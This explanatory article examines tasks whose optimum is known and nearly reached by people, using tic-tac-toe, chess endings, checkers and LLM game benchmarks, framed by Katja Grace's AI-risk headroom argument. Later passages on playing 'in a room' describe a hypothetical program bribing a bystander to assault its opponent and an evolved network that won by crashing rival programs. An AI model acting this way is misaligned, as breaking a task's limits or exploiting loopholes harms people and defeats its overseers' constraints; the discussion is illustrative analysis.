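# Tasks with a known optimum that humans already nearly reach

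## What it means for a task to leave little room above human level

The room above human level at a task, also called headroom, is the gap between the best human performance and the optimum, which is the best possible performance. Both depend on the rules of the task and on how performance is measured, such as by games not lost, moves used, seconds taken, or the share of a fuel's energy recovered. For many tasks, nobody knows how large the gap is. For a few, people know what the optimum is and come close to it, so a machine could not do much better, however intelligent it was.

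AI can vastly surpass people at a task only if there is ample room above human level, and some tasks have almost none. The researcher Katja Grace (2022) raised this point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous for humanity. Part of that argument is that AI systems would surpass people by enough to overpower them. Grace wrote that it is an open question how much room there is in the domains that would matter. She guessed "a lot", but did not find this obvious. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a reply to her list, states more confidently that there is a lot, while AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, an essay on how widely people differ in ability, explicitly leaves the question aside.

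### Tasks with little room and tasks with much

Grace names three kinds of task that leave little room above human level. In the first, people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. Her examples are winning at tic-tac-toe, solving Rubik's Cubes reliably and extracting calories from fuel. In the second, people already get most of the value. Most of what makes a fork useful is having prongs on a handle, and Grace supposes that forks are already 95% as good as they can be. Machines might improve forks more than twice as fast as human designers do and still never produce a fork worth twice as much. In the third, better performance quickly becomes intractable. There are theoretical limits on how well anyone can do certain classes of computation, and chaotic systems are hard to predict, so AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

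Her list of tasks that probably have a lot of room is longer by one:

- Competitive tasks. Being a little better than an opponent keeps paying for as long as the opponent keeps competing. Grace adds a qualification: such a contest is zero-sum, so machines could beat people at it without getting more out of it than people ever did.
- Tasks at which doing the job twice as fast is twice as good, and thinking time sets the pace.
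- Tasks whose optimum is probably far above anything yet seen. Chess might be one, if theory could show how high ratings must climb before play becomes perfect. Grace said that she did not know.
- Tasks that people do by inefficient methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so one could perhaps have predicted before calculators existed that a machine would outrun them at sums. Grace suspects that she herself thinks about macroeconomics with her intuitions about water.

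A task can leave little room above human level on one measure and a lot on another. A careful bookkeeper gets nearly every sum right, which leaves little room to improve on accuracy. But a computer can do the same arithmetic billions of times faster, according to *relative ability*, a wiki page that grades machine performance against human performance.

### A known optimum, and people near it

In tic-tac-toe and the other tasks on Grace's list, people know the optimum and perform close to it, but either can be true without the other.

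Chess endings have a known optimum that people miss. In any chess position, each player has a best result, whether a win, a draw or a loss, that they can guarantee whatever the opponent does. For positions with only a few pieces left, computers have worked backward from finished games to build complete tables of these results. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used such a table, covering up to six pieces, to judge human moves. They drew on about 200 million amateur games from an internet chess server and about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. They took every position with six pieces or fewer in which the player to move could still guarantee at least a draw, which gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened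 the result the player could guarantee.

The chance of a blunder depends heavily on how many of the legal moves are blunders. Call that share β; it is also the rate at which someone choosing moves at random would go wrong. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model fits the human error rates quite well. In it, a player is *c* times likelier to pick any given sound move than any given blunder, so the blunder rate is

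β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β).

The best fit was *c* ≈ 15 for the amateurs and *c* ≈ 100 for the tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates are about 38% and 8%. Many of the amateurs were playing games with three minutes per side, which accounts for some of the gap. The optimum is exact here, and even very strong players fall short of it, by an amount that varies considerably with the position. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at β = 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at β = 0.3. Any single figure for how close people come to perfect endgame play therefore averages over easy and hard positions.

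The reverse case, in which humans are near an unknown optimum, is harder to demonstrate because they can't show how close they are. Forks may be an example, since Grace's 95% is a supposition and nobody has proved what the best fork would be. Checkers was similar until 2007, when a computer proof established what perfect play achieves. Its best players had seldom lost, but nobody had proved how close they were to perfect play. This matters for *relative ability* because only knowledge of the absolute limit can rule out performance far above the human level.

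The usual grading of machines at games runs from sub-human (worse than most people) through par-human (similar to most), high-human (better than most) and superhuman (better than all) to optimal (nobody could do better). As *relative ability* points out, a machine can be optimal without being superhuman. People can play tic-tac-toe optimally after a little training, so a machine that plays it optimally is not better than all of them. Chess programs are superhuman because they beat every human player, but no one can show that they are optimal.

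### Where the figure for the optimum comes from

People who state an optimum may have got it in several ways, and some deserve more trust than others.

Proof is the strongest evidence that an optimum is known. A game is solved when someone has proved its result under perfect play. It is weakly solved if a perfect strategy is known from the starting position, and strongly solved if one is known from every legal position, including those a perfect player would never reach. The chess tables amount to a strong solution for the endings they cover. More intelligence cannot overturn such a result as long as the rules stay the same.

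An optimum can also be calculated from a model of the task. Someone who predicts the roll of a fair die will be right one time in six in the long run, however clever they are. The other five-sixths is irreducible error, the failure rate that remains even for an ideal decision-maker because the available evidence does not determine the answer. This limit holds only if the model is accurate. If the die is biased, someone who notices can do better than one in six.

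Physical law sets a third kind of limit. For example, no furnace can release more energy than its fuel and air contain. The best furnace anyone could build may still fall short of that limit, so using it as the optimum can make the room above human level look larger than it is.

A record is a much weaker reference point than a known optimum because it is only the best performance so far, but researchers often have nothing better to measure against. On Atari video games, a standard test for learning programs, they usually set random play at 0% and a reference human player at 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on that scale and got a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a strong program of the period, had a median of 200%, so it was superhuman by the usual measure but far behind the best people. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*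 (2022) therefore set 100% at the world record instead. Programs can still score above 100% on the new scale, which would be impossible if the record were the optimum.

Benchmarks still commonly score machines against people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, scores a machine by how few actions it uses compared with a person. Ten members of the public try each puzzle environment. Those who finish a level are ranked by the number of actions they used, and the baseline is a performer from the middle of that ranking (third place when four or five finish, for instance). A machine that equals this baseline has matched a capable person, but the baseline doesn't show how few actions would suffice.

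### Which rules, and which people

Grace limits her claim about tic-tac-toe to machines "playing within the rules". Another wiki page, *real is rich*, lists ways a player in a real room could win at chess outside the rules, such as bribing the opponent, drugging them, or switching the pieces while they look away. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich when it has too many possibilities, and they are too irregular, for people to search for all the best strategies, and when what people know of its workings does not let them easily set absolute bounds on what someone could achieve there. It places tic-tac-toe on paper at one end of a spectrum and the real world at the other. According to *real is rich*, almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all anyone knows. That would make proved optima rare outside games. It would not show that people are far from the optimum, because without a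 bound the distance is unknown, so Grace's question remains open.

The comparison must also specify whether humans work with only their own minds and hands or can use instruments, software and accumulated designs. Grace calls human-level capability "a moving target" for this reason, and thinks the fair comparison for an advanced AI system is with people who have the best current tools, including other AI. She wrote that a system that makes art on its own initiative would be much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person in late 2022, who could use image generators. In the chess endings, there is no room above a player who can look up the table, but the same player may blunder without it.

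A machine can eventually become so good at a task that human advice no longer improves its performance. *relative ability* calls such a machine "efficient" at the task, and dates this stage in computer chess to around 2016, when teams of people and programs were starting to lose to programs alone. Since then, the strength of a person playing chess with a program's help has come mostly from the program.

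### Three ways to state the room

Suppose that a person succeeds at some task 99% of the time, a machine succeeds 99.99% of the time, and the optimum is 100%. How much better is the machine? There are at least three reasonable ways to answer. One can take the difference between the success rates. One can divide the person's failure rate by the machine's. Or one can ask what share of the span each has covered, which is how far a performer has come from some baseline towards the optimum:

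(performer − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

| Way of stating it | Person | Machine | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rate | 99% | 99.99% | 0.99 points |
| Ratio of failures, per 10,000 attempts | 100 | 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Share of the span, baseline 50% | 98% | 99.98% | 1.98 points |
| Share of the span, baseline 98% | 50% | 99.5% | 49.5 points |

If a person fails once in 100 attempts and a machine fails once in 10,000, their success rates differ by less than one percentage point, so the person had almost no room to improve. Measured by the ratio of their failure rates, the machine is a hundred times as reliable, and a later machine that failed once in a million attempts would be a hundred times better again. When the optimum is 100%, this ratio can keep growing until a machine never fails. Grace's remark that machines cannot solve Rubik's Cubes "much more reliably"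 than people therefore holds for the difference but could be false for the ratio.

A small difference between the human failure rate and the optimum can be a large share of human failures only where the optimum allows almost no failures. If a guessing task has an irreducible error of 30% and people fail 31% of the time, the difference is about one percentage point, and a perfect guesser would remove only about 3% of the failures.

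Share of the span is useful for comparing tasks scored in different units, though the table shows how much it depends on the baseline. Atari Pong is a convenient example because the optimum follows from the rules. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the best possible margin is 21. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives the standard reference margins as −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a professional human tester. The tester therefore covers about 85% of the span from random to perfect play. On the usual scale, with random play at 0% and the tester at 100%, a perfect player would score only 118%, so a machine whose lead over the human looks modest may have no room left to improve.

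Which figure matters depends on the consequences of a failure. If each attempt stands alone and a failure does little harm, the 0.99-point gain roughly measures the machine's value. If many steps must all succeed, the failure rate matters most. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calculates that a job of 100 independent steps succeeds 36.6% of the time when each step succeeds 99% of the time, and only 0.6% of the time when each succeeds 95% of the time. At 99.99% per step, the same job succeeds about 99% of the time. The paper uses AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase "march of nines" for the observation that each further nine of reliability takes roughly as much engineering effort as the one before.

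That arithmetic assumes that failures occur at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) criticizes average success rates because they don't distinguish a system that always fails on the same few tasks from one that fails unpredictably at the same rate. Both may score 99%, but people can avoid giving the first system the tasks it is known to fail, while any long job given to the second may fail without warning.

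## Tic-tac-toe, where any careful player can play perfectly

In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, one with X and the other with O. X moves first. The first player to get three marks in a row, column or diagonal wins, and the game is a draw if the grid fills without such a line. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is always a draw, so the most a player can guarantee is not to lose. People can learn to do this from eight short rules, so the game fits Grace's class of tasks with a known optimum that humans nearly reach.

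### Finding the result of perfect play

Two players could fill the nine squares in 362,880 different orders (9 × 8 × 7 and so on down to 1). Many games end before the grid is full, so there are only 255,168 possible games. X wins 131,184 of them, O wins 77,904, and the other 46,080 are draws. The players can reach 5,478 different positions, counting the empty grid. If rotations and mirror images are counted as the same, there are 26,830 games and 765 positions.

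Perfect play leads to a draw, even though fewer than one in five of the possible games ends in one. Minimax, a procedure that works backward from finished games, shows this. A finished game scores +1 if X won, 0 if it was a draw and −1 if O won. X wants the highest score and O wants the lowest. An unfinished position therefore takes the highest score among the positions X can move to if it is X's turn, and the lowest score among the positions O can move to if it is O's turn.

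In the position below, it is X's turn. The squares are numbered 1 to 9 from the top left, and squares 3, 4 and 9 are empty.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| X | O | *3* |
| *4* | O | X |
| O | X | *9* |

Only six continuations are possible:

| X plays | O replies | X's last move | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 9 | X wins | +1 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | Draw | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | none | O wins | −1 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | Draw | 0 |
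| 9 | 3 | none | O wins | −1 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | X wins | +1 |

If X plays 3, O has one reply that loses and one that draws. O chooses the draw, so playing 3 is worth 0. If X plays 4 or 9, O can win at once by playing 3, so each of those moves is worth −1. Therefore 3 is X's only sound move, and the position is a draw with perfect play.

A computer can repeat this for every position, working back to the empty grid, which is worth 0. The calculation also gives the best result and moves from every other position, so tic-tac-toe is strongly solved.

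Half of the result, that X can always get at least a draw, can be proved without a computer. Suppose O had a strategy that always won. X could put a first mark anywhere and then follow O's strategy, as if moving second. The extra mark could never hurt X, and if the strategy called for a square that X already held, X could mark any other square instead. Both players could then always win, which is impossible, so O has no such strategy and X can always get at least a draw. The other half is that O can always get at least a draw too. Proving this only requires finding a safe reply for O, and safe moves after it, against each of X's three distinct openings (a corner, a side or the centre).

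### Eight rules that a person can follow

Nobody needs to remember 765 positions. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, used a short list of rules in a tic-tac-toe program of 1972, and a person can use the same list. On each turn, the player follows the first rule that applies:

1. Win: complete a line of three.
2. Block: if the opponent has two in a line and the third square is empty, take it.
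3. Fork: make two threats at once, since the opponent can block only one.
4. Block a fork: take the square where the opponent could fork. If there are several, make two in a row so that the opponent has to block, as long as the block doesn't itself create a fork.
5. Take the centre.
6. Take the corner opposite one that the opponent holds.
7. Take any empty corner.
8. Take any empty side.

Rule 4 is the hardest to apply. Suppose X holds two opposite corners and O holds the centre. X can now fork by taking either of the other corners. If O takes one of those corners, X must block in the last one, which gives X two threats at once. O should take a side instead. This forces X to block on the opposite side, where X gets no fork.

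Children learn the game in stages. According to the University of Northern Iowa's *Tic-Tac-Toe*, three-year-olds often believe that both players win if both get three in a row. Kevin Crowley and Robert Siegler found in their 1993 study, *Flexible Strategy Use in Young Children's Tic-Tac-Toe*, that children's strategies consist of rules, which they add one at a time. Skirzyński and Wasilewski's *Flexible Strategy Use in Soar's Tic-Tac-Toe* describes the study's experiments, in which children in kindergarten and primary school played a series of games against an opponent that followed an algorithm. Children can also recognize a better strategy before they use it. In *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains*, Siegler and Crowley found that nine-year-olds whose own strategy was only to win or block when they could judged forking to be smarter.

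Adults can fall for the trap that rule 4 avoids. In *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in a Distributed Problem Solving*, Zhang (1993) had 80 undergraduates play against a computer, 20 of them on the ordinary layout. The computer always opened in a corner and could not lose. To draw, a student had to take the centre, then any side, and then block every threat. A mistake on either of the first two moves always lost the game. The students knew they could not win and that some strategy would always draw. They played until they had drawn ten games in a row or played 50 games.

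The other students played versions of the same game that looked different. In one, the players took turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that added up to 15 won. The nine numbers fit into a three-by-three magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so each winning set of numbers corresponds to a line on the grid. Every position therefore has the same best moves as in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Yet Zhang found that significantly fewer students mastered the number version within 50 games, and students playing it took longer to get their first draw. How close people come to the optimum depends on how the game looks as well as on its rules, because players of the number version have to work out sums instead of seeing lines on a grid.

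These experiments measured how people learn, and Zhang's computer set the same trap every time, so they do not show how often adults make mistakes in everyday games. The main reason to think any careful adult can play perfectly is that there is so little to learn.

### Playing against people who make mistakes

A perfect player never loses, but can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. Minimax gives all nine opening moves the same score, 0, because it scores them against perfect replies. Against an opponent who might make a mistake, some openings are better than others. A corner opening leaves O one safe reply out of eight, the centre. A centre opening leaves four, the corners. A side opening also leaves four: the centre, the two corners next to X's mark and the opposite side.

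Suppose O picks squares at random and X opens in a corner. If O happens to take the centre, X takes the opposite corner. Four of the six squares left, the sides, are now safe for O. After that, O has to block twice, finding the right square out of four and then the right one out of two. The chance that O escapes with a draw is

1/8 × 4/6 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/96.

Now suppose X opens in the centre. If O takes a corner, X takes the corner opposite it, which leaves O two safe squares out of six, followed by the same two blocks. The chance of a draw is

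4/8 × 2/6 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/48.

O is twice as likely to escape after the centre opening, although both openings are perfect play.

People don't choose squares at random, so the pattern of their mistakes can matter more than the number of safe replies. The centre lies on four lines, each corner on three and each side on two. Zhang expected people to prefer squares on more lines, and students on the ordinary layout did choose the centre for their first move more often than students playing the disguised versions chose its equivalent. A player who always takes the free square on the most lines, except to win or block a threat, correctly answers a corner opening with the centre, but then takes a corner and loses. After a centre opening, the same player takes two corners in a row, and both are safe.

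| How O plays | X opens in a corner | X opens in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Always a draw | Always a draw |
| At random | X wins 95 games in 96 | X wins 47 games in 48 |
| Takes the square on the most lines, but wins or blocks when possible | X always wins | Always a draw |

Success at tic-tac-toe can be measured by games not lost or by games won. A careful person can already avoid losing 100% of the time, whoever the opponent is. The best possible win rate depends on the opponent, and a player who can predict the opponent's mistakes will win more often than one who picks among sound moves at random. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a page from the AI alignment wiki Arbital, lists choosing a move that is especially likely to fool the opponent as one way to win a real game. People can do that too in a game as small as tic-tac-toe. A person who opens in the corner against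 a random player wins about 99% of the time, so a machine moving first could win at most about one more game in a hundred against that opponent.

### Machines that play perfectly and machines that do not

In 1952, Sandy Douglas wrote a program for the University of Cambridge's EDSAC computer that played perfect tic-tac-toe against a human opponent.

In 1961, Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built a machine that learned to play tic-tac-toe. They had no computer readily available, so they made it from 304 matchboxes and called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. MENACE always moved first. Each box stood for a position it might face, with rotations and reflections merged, and held coloured beads that stood for the possible moves. To choose a move, the operator shook the box for the current position and played the move shown by the bead that rolled to the front. After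 a win, the operator returned each bead used to its box and added three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator returned the beads and added one more to each box used. After a loss, the operator removed the beads used, which made those moves less likely in later games.

Michie played the optimal strategy in a tournament against MENACE, and after about 20 games they were drawing consistently. MENACE started with no strategy and learned only from results. A box can improve only when a game reaches its position, so MENACE could draw with Michie without having learned the right move in all 304 boxes.

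Large language models choose moves by reasoning in text rather than searching every position as a minimax program does, and many still make mistakes. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested nine models on tic-tac-toe. Each model played 100 games, moving first in half, against a minimax program that chose at random among equally good moves. It played another 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. To score individual moves, Rada and Lisý counted only positions in which at least one legal move was a mistake.

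| Model | Sound moves against perfect play | Draws against perfect play | Losses against perfect play | Wins against random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 76 | 22 | 89 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 84 | 16 | 91 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 91 | 9 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 96 | 4 | 95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99 | 1 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100 | 0 | 93 |

GPT-5 nano's other two games against the perfect opponent ended when it failed to give a legal move. It failed to choose a sound move 12% of the time, the worst rate among the nine models. Against perfect play, a single mistake loses the game. GPT-5.4 erred on 1.9% of the scored moves and lost four games, which implies that a mistake was possible on a little over two moves per game. This also explains GPT-5 nano's 76 draws, since a player who is right 88% of the time will be right twice in a row about 77% of the time.

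Gemini 3.1 Pro drew every game against the perfect program, as a careful person would, and won 93 of 100 against random play. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash made mistakes against the perfect program but won slightly more games against random play. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they fit the point about openings, since a player can make only sound moves and still give a weak opponent fewer chances to go wrong.

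More computation helped the weaker models. Rada and Lisý found that GPT-5 nano chose a sound move 73.1% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 88.0% at its highest, where it generated about seven times as much text per move. They also gave it a memory of earlier games, with comments on each move and general rules drawn from them. With this memory, it drew 86.8% of its games at the medium setting, compared with 81.8% when the memory stored only moves and results.

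Rada and Lisý also disguised the game, partly to test whether the models were only recalling familiar positions. One disguise was the number game that Zhang's students had found hard. None of the nine models did worse at it than at the ordinary game, and GPT-5.4 made no mistakes. Some models did worse with other disguises. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's share of sound moves fell from 95.6% to 70.3% when a story about crossing a river in three jumps replaced the grid. Rada and Lisý concluded that faulty recall does not fully explain the mistakes, though they noted that a model may still use memorized strategies once it recognizes the game.

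Training a model on the correct answers does not guarantee perfect play either. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, used minimax to label every legal position with its best moves, then trained three small language models by rewarding them for choosing those moves. The trained models picked a best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 8.0% for untrained models answering in the same format. A person who understands that the four corners are equivalent has much less to learn, but the trained models chose corresponding moves on rotated or reflected versions of the same board only a little over half the time.

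*TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on finding the best next move in about 100 ordinary tic-tac-toe positions. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 79.6% correctly and DeepSeek-R1 88.9%. Every position contained a win, a necessary block or a fork, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. Results for larger models have improved since that study.

The models did much worse at Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. With perfect play, the first player is known to win on the 41st move. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play ten games each against Monte Carlo tree search, a strong but imperfect opponent that judges moves by playing out many random games from them. The models lost all 30 games, even though they moved first, and so had a winning position, in half of them. They made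 10.3 moves per game on average, about half as many as they would have made with perfect play on both sides. All three had beaten a random opponent in every game.

Ten games per model is a small sample, and a true win rate as high as 28% would be consistent with no wins in ten. Even so, the results show that a known optimum can be out of reach for a machine that is capable in other ways. The optimum limits how much better than people a machine can become, but doesn't ensure that it will play as well as they do. Performance also depends on the method, since a simple program that searches the whole game plays perfectly, and a language model that wrote and ran one would too.

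### Playing on paper and playing in a room

The proof that tic-tac-toe is a draw covers only marks on nine squares. In *Logical game*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a game treated this way a "logical game". Nothing exists in it except the board and two players, and the rules cannot be broken. A real game also includes the players' bodies or hardware and the room around them.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* argues that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, as long as the player cannot affect anything outside the game. Its deliberately far-fetched example of breaking that condition is a program that uses its computer's transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The example is meant to show that the proof that the person can avoid losing covers only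 moves on the board.

Logical tic-tac-toe is a narrow domain, because people can work through every possible game. Yudkowsky thinks an indisputably narrow domain generally has to be imaginary like this, because everything in the real universe interacts. Even a pebble thrown on Earth exerts a slight gravitational pull on the Moon. On this view, a real game of tic-tac-toe is richer than chess or Go considered purely as logical games.

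A program has won a variant of tic-tac-toe by making its opponents crash. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a contest in a 1997 graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, which keeps and varies the networks that win most often. The network could choose very distant squares, and evolution favoured versions that did so on their first move, even though this did nothing to build a line of five. The rival programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

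Nobody had designed this trick, and the network didn't need to understand computer memory to use it. It worked because the contest allowed an unlimited board and counted a crash as a loss. It would fail in ordinary tic-tac-toe against a program that stores nine squares and rejects any other move. People can block particular loopholes this way, but they would have to think of each one, whereas the minimax proof covers every possible move on the board.

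Grace's example still holds because she limited it to playing within the rules. Crashing the opponent's program is not better tic-tac-toe, and no amount of intelligence will beat a careful player by legal moves alone. But it is safe to assume that a machine given a simple task can have little advantage over people only if the machine's actions are as limited as the moves in the game. Otherwise, the proof no longer gives the optimum for what the machine can achieve. That optimum might be far above human level or only slightly above it, and the rules of tic-tac-toe do not determine which.

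## Checkers, where one human champion came close to perfect play

Checkers, also called draughts, has too many positions for anyone to work through by hand. Each player starts with 12 pieces on an eight-by-eight board, and the game uses only half of the squares. Pieces move one square diagonally forward and capture by jumping over an opposing piece. A piece that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backward. Players must capture when they can, and a player with no pieces or no legal moves loses.

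Like tic-tac-toe, checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Grandmasters had believed this for decades before *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) announced a proof. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, had led the work since 1989. *A Checkered Career* (Belsky, 1992) reported that he already thought checkers was solvable in the same way as tic-tac-toe and expected to know the result within the decade.

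People had called checkers solved long before that. In 1962, AI pioneer Arthur Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealy, who advertised himself as a master. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, trace the claim to press coverage of this game, in which Nealy made a trivial mistake. Nealy won a match against the program a year later without losing a game, and in 1965 two leading players beat it in all eight of their games. Beating a person does not show that a program plays perfectly, and Samuel did not overestimate his program's strength.

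### Working backward from the end of the game

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. A computer examining a million positions a second would need about 16 million years to go through them all. Schaeffer's team instead worked backward from finished games and forward from the starting position until the two calculations met.

The backward part, called retrograde analysis, began with positions that have one piece, which the side with the piece wins. The team then worked out every position with two pieces, then three, and so on, using the same backward reasoning that solves tic-tac-toe. They could work in this order because no move in checkers adds a piece to the board. Unlike tic-tac-toe, a game of checkers can repeat positions endlessly, so a position counts as a draw if neither player can force a win.

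| Pieces on the board | Positions | Database finished |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 7.4 million | 1989 |
| 8 or fewer | 444 billion | 1996 |
| 10 or fewer | 39 trillion | 2005 |
| 24 or fewer (the whole game) | 500 billion billion | Never |

The eight-piece database took seven years. Schaeffer then decided computers were not powerful enough to go further and suspended the work in 1997, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved*. When he resumed in 2001, newer machines computed the same database in a month.

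The ten-piece database covers fewer than one in ten million of the game's positions, but some of its entries are far beyond what a person could work out. In one position, forcing a win takes 279 moves, counting both players' moves.

### Searching forward from the first move

The forward search had to connect the starting position to the database without examining every possible game. To prove that a player can always draw, a computer needs only one good move for that player at each turn, but it must check every reply by the opponent. Schaeffer and Lake estimated that, in the best case, this reduces the work to about the square root of the number of positions. Mandatory captures also helped, because they quickly reduce the number of pieces to ten.

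Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves. One of them is 9–13, which moves a piece from square 9 to square 13. White has seven replies to it. The team proved that one reply leads to a draw and that Black can get at least a draw against each of the other six. So Black can always get at least a draw by opening with 9–13.

The team still had to show that Black cannot win with any of the other six opening moves. For five of them, the team needed to examine only one White reply, after which Black has to capture. For the sixth, 12–16, they chose one White reply and examined all seven of Black's continuations. The whole proof therefore uses 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

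One program managed the proof and sent unresolved positions to other computers, about 50 on average in the final year. Each computer first ran Chinook, the team's playing program, which estimates how far ahead one side is. If Chinook could not settle the result, another program tried to prove it. The managing program used Chinook's estimates to decide where to search next. At first it treated any estimated advantage above a set threshold as a win and completed a proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold and repeated the process until it accepted only proven wins.

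The stored proof contains about 10 million positions, and each represents a search of roughly 10 million more. The total is about 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the game. The computation finished in late April 2007, according to the university's announcement, *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007).

The proof is too long to check by reading, so Schaeffer and colleagues verified the results by computer, and other researchers independently verified important parts. Schaeffer's team also compared the main lines of play with published human analysis and found no errors in the computer's results and only unimportant ones in the human analysis. This suggests that expert players already understood those lines well.

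### What the proof leaves open

Checkers is only weakly solved, meaning that a program with the proof can always get at least a draw from the normal starting position, with either colour. A strong solution would give full information on every legal position, and ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* wrongly described the result that way. Schaeffer and colleagues thought a strong solution was unlikely to come soon, since it might take up a million terabytes even with excellent compression.

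Most positions with more than ten pieces still have no proved result. The proof follows one sound strategy for each side, so it can omit positions that arise only when both players depart from those strategies. It also may not show how to win after an opponent's losing mistake, because the team only had to prove a draw. For six of Black's seven opening moves, the published proof shows that Black cannot force a win, but not whether the move draws or loses.

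These gaps make it harder to measure people against the optimum. Anderson and colleagues used endgame tables that gave the result of every chess position they studied. In checkers, a researcher could look up the ending of a championship game but would need new searches to judge many of the earlier moves.

### Marion Tinsley's record

Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor in Florida, was the strongest checkers player in history. According to *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996), he played thousands of games in the last 45 years of his life, including casual ones, and lost only seven, two of them to the program Chinook. After 1950 he won every tournament he entered outright except his last, in 1994, when he tied for first with Chinook and the grandmaster Don Lafferty.

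Other counts of Tinsley's losses differ. *Checkers Is Solved* gives three between 1950 and 1991, while the University of Alberta's short biography *Marion Tinsley* gives nine since 1954. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 games, even nine losses would be less than 0.5% of them.

Tinsley's low loss rate does not prove that he played almost perfectly. Opponents may have missed chances to punish his mistakes, and Schaeffer notes that most of them played for a draw because they thought trying to win was hopeless. Chinook took more risks, so its games against Tinsley were a harder test.

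Tinsley and Chinook first played a match in 1990, an exhibition that Tinsley won with one win and 13 draws. In the game he won, he responded to Chinook's tenth move by saying, "You're going to regret that." Chinook had searched 20 moves ahead and rated its own position as better. Tinsley later wrote that by his next move he had seen through to the end of the game and knew he would win. Schaeffer and Lake report that a stronger version of Chinook, with a larger database, later proved Tinsley right by showing that the tenth move lost and that another move would have drawn.

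### The matches of 1992 and 1994

Tinsley beat Chinook in a world title match in London in August 1992, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* describes every game, including game 7, in which Tinsley missed a win.

| Game | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chinook chose a losing move when another would have drawn | Tinsley won |
| 7 | Chinook reached a lost position, but Tinsley missed the win | Draw |
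| 8 | Tinsley chose a weaker move to simplify a complicated position | Chinook won |
| 14 | Tinsley made a mistake in an even position | Chinook won |
| 18 | Chinook stopped working in a drawn position, and its team resigned | Tinsley won |
| 25 | Chinook ran out of stored opening moves and defended badly | Tinsley won |
| 39 | Chinook passed up a drawing move when it needed a win | Tinsley won |

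Tinsley lost about 5% of the games, more than ten times his career rate. He made a mistake that seems to have changed the result in three of the 38 games they actually played. The players agreed to a draw in game 12 without playing it, to settle a dispute over a computer crash in game 11. The count of three relies on the players' analysis and Chinook's searches in 1992, not on proved values, so it may be too high or too low. Some drawn games could also contain mistakes that cancelled out, as in game 7.

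Tinsley scored 20.5 points out of 39, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Perfect play guarantees only a draw in each game, or 19.5 points in total. Tinsley scored more than that because Chinook made mistakes and stopped working in game 18. A perfect player in his place would have avoided both losses and might have won more games.

They met again in Boston in August 1994 and drew the first six games of a planned 20. Tinsley then resigned the match and his title because of his health. Doctors diagnosed him with cancer about a week later, and he died in April 1995. Schaeffer (2019) recalls the victory as bittersweet after nearly two years of preparing for the rematch. The six draws are consistent with both playing close to perfectly, but they do not settle which was better.

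### How often masters give up a draw

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of championship games with solved positions, so any judgment of how close Tinsley came to perfect play is mostly an inference from his results.

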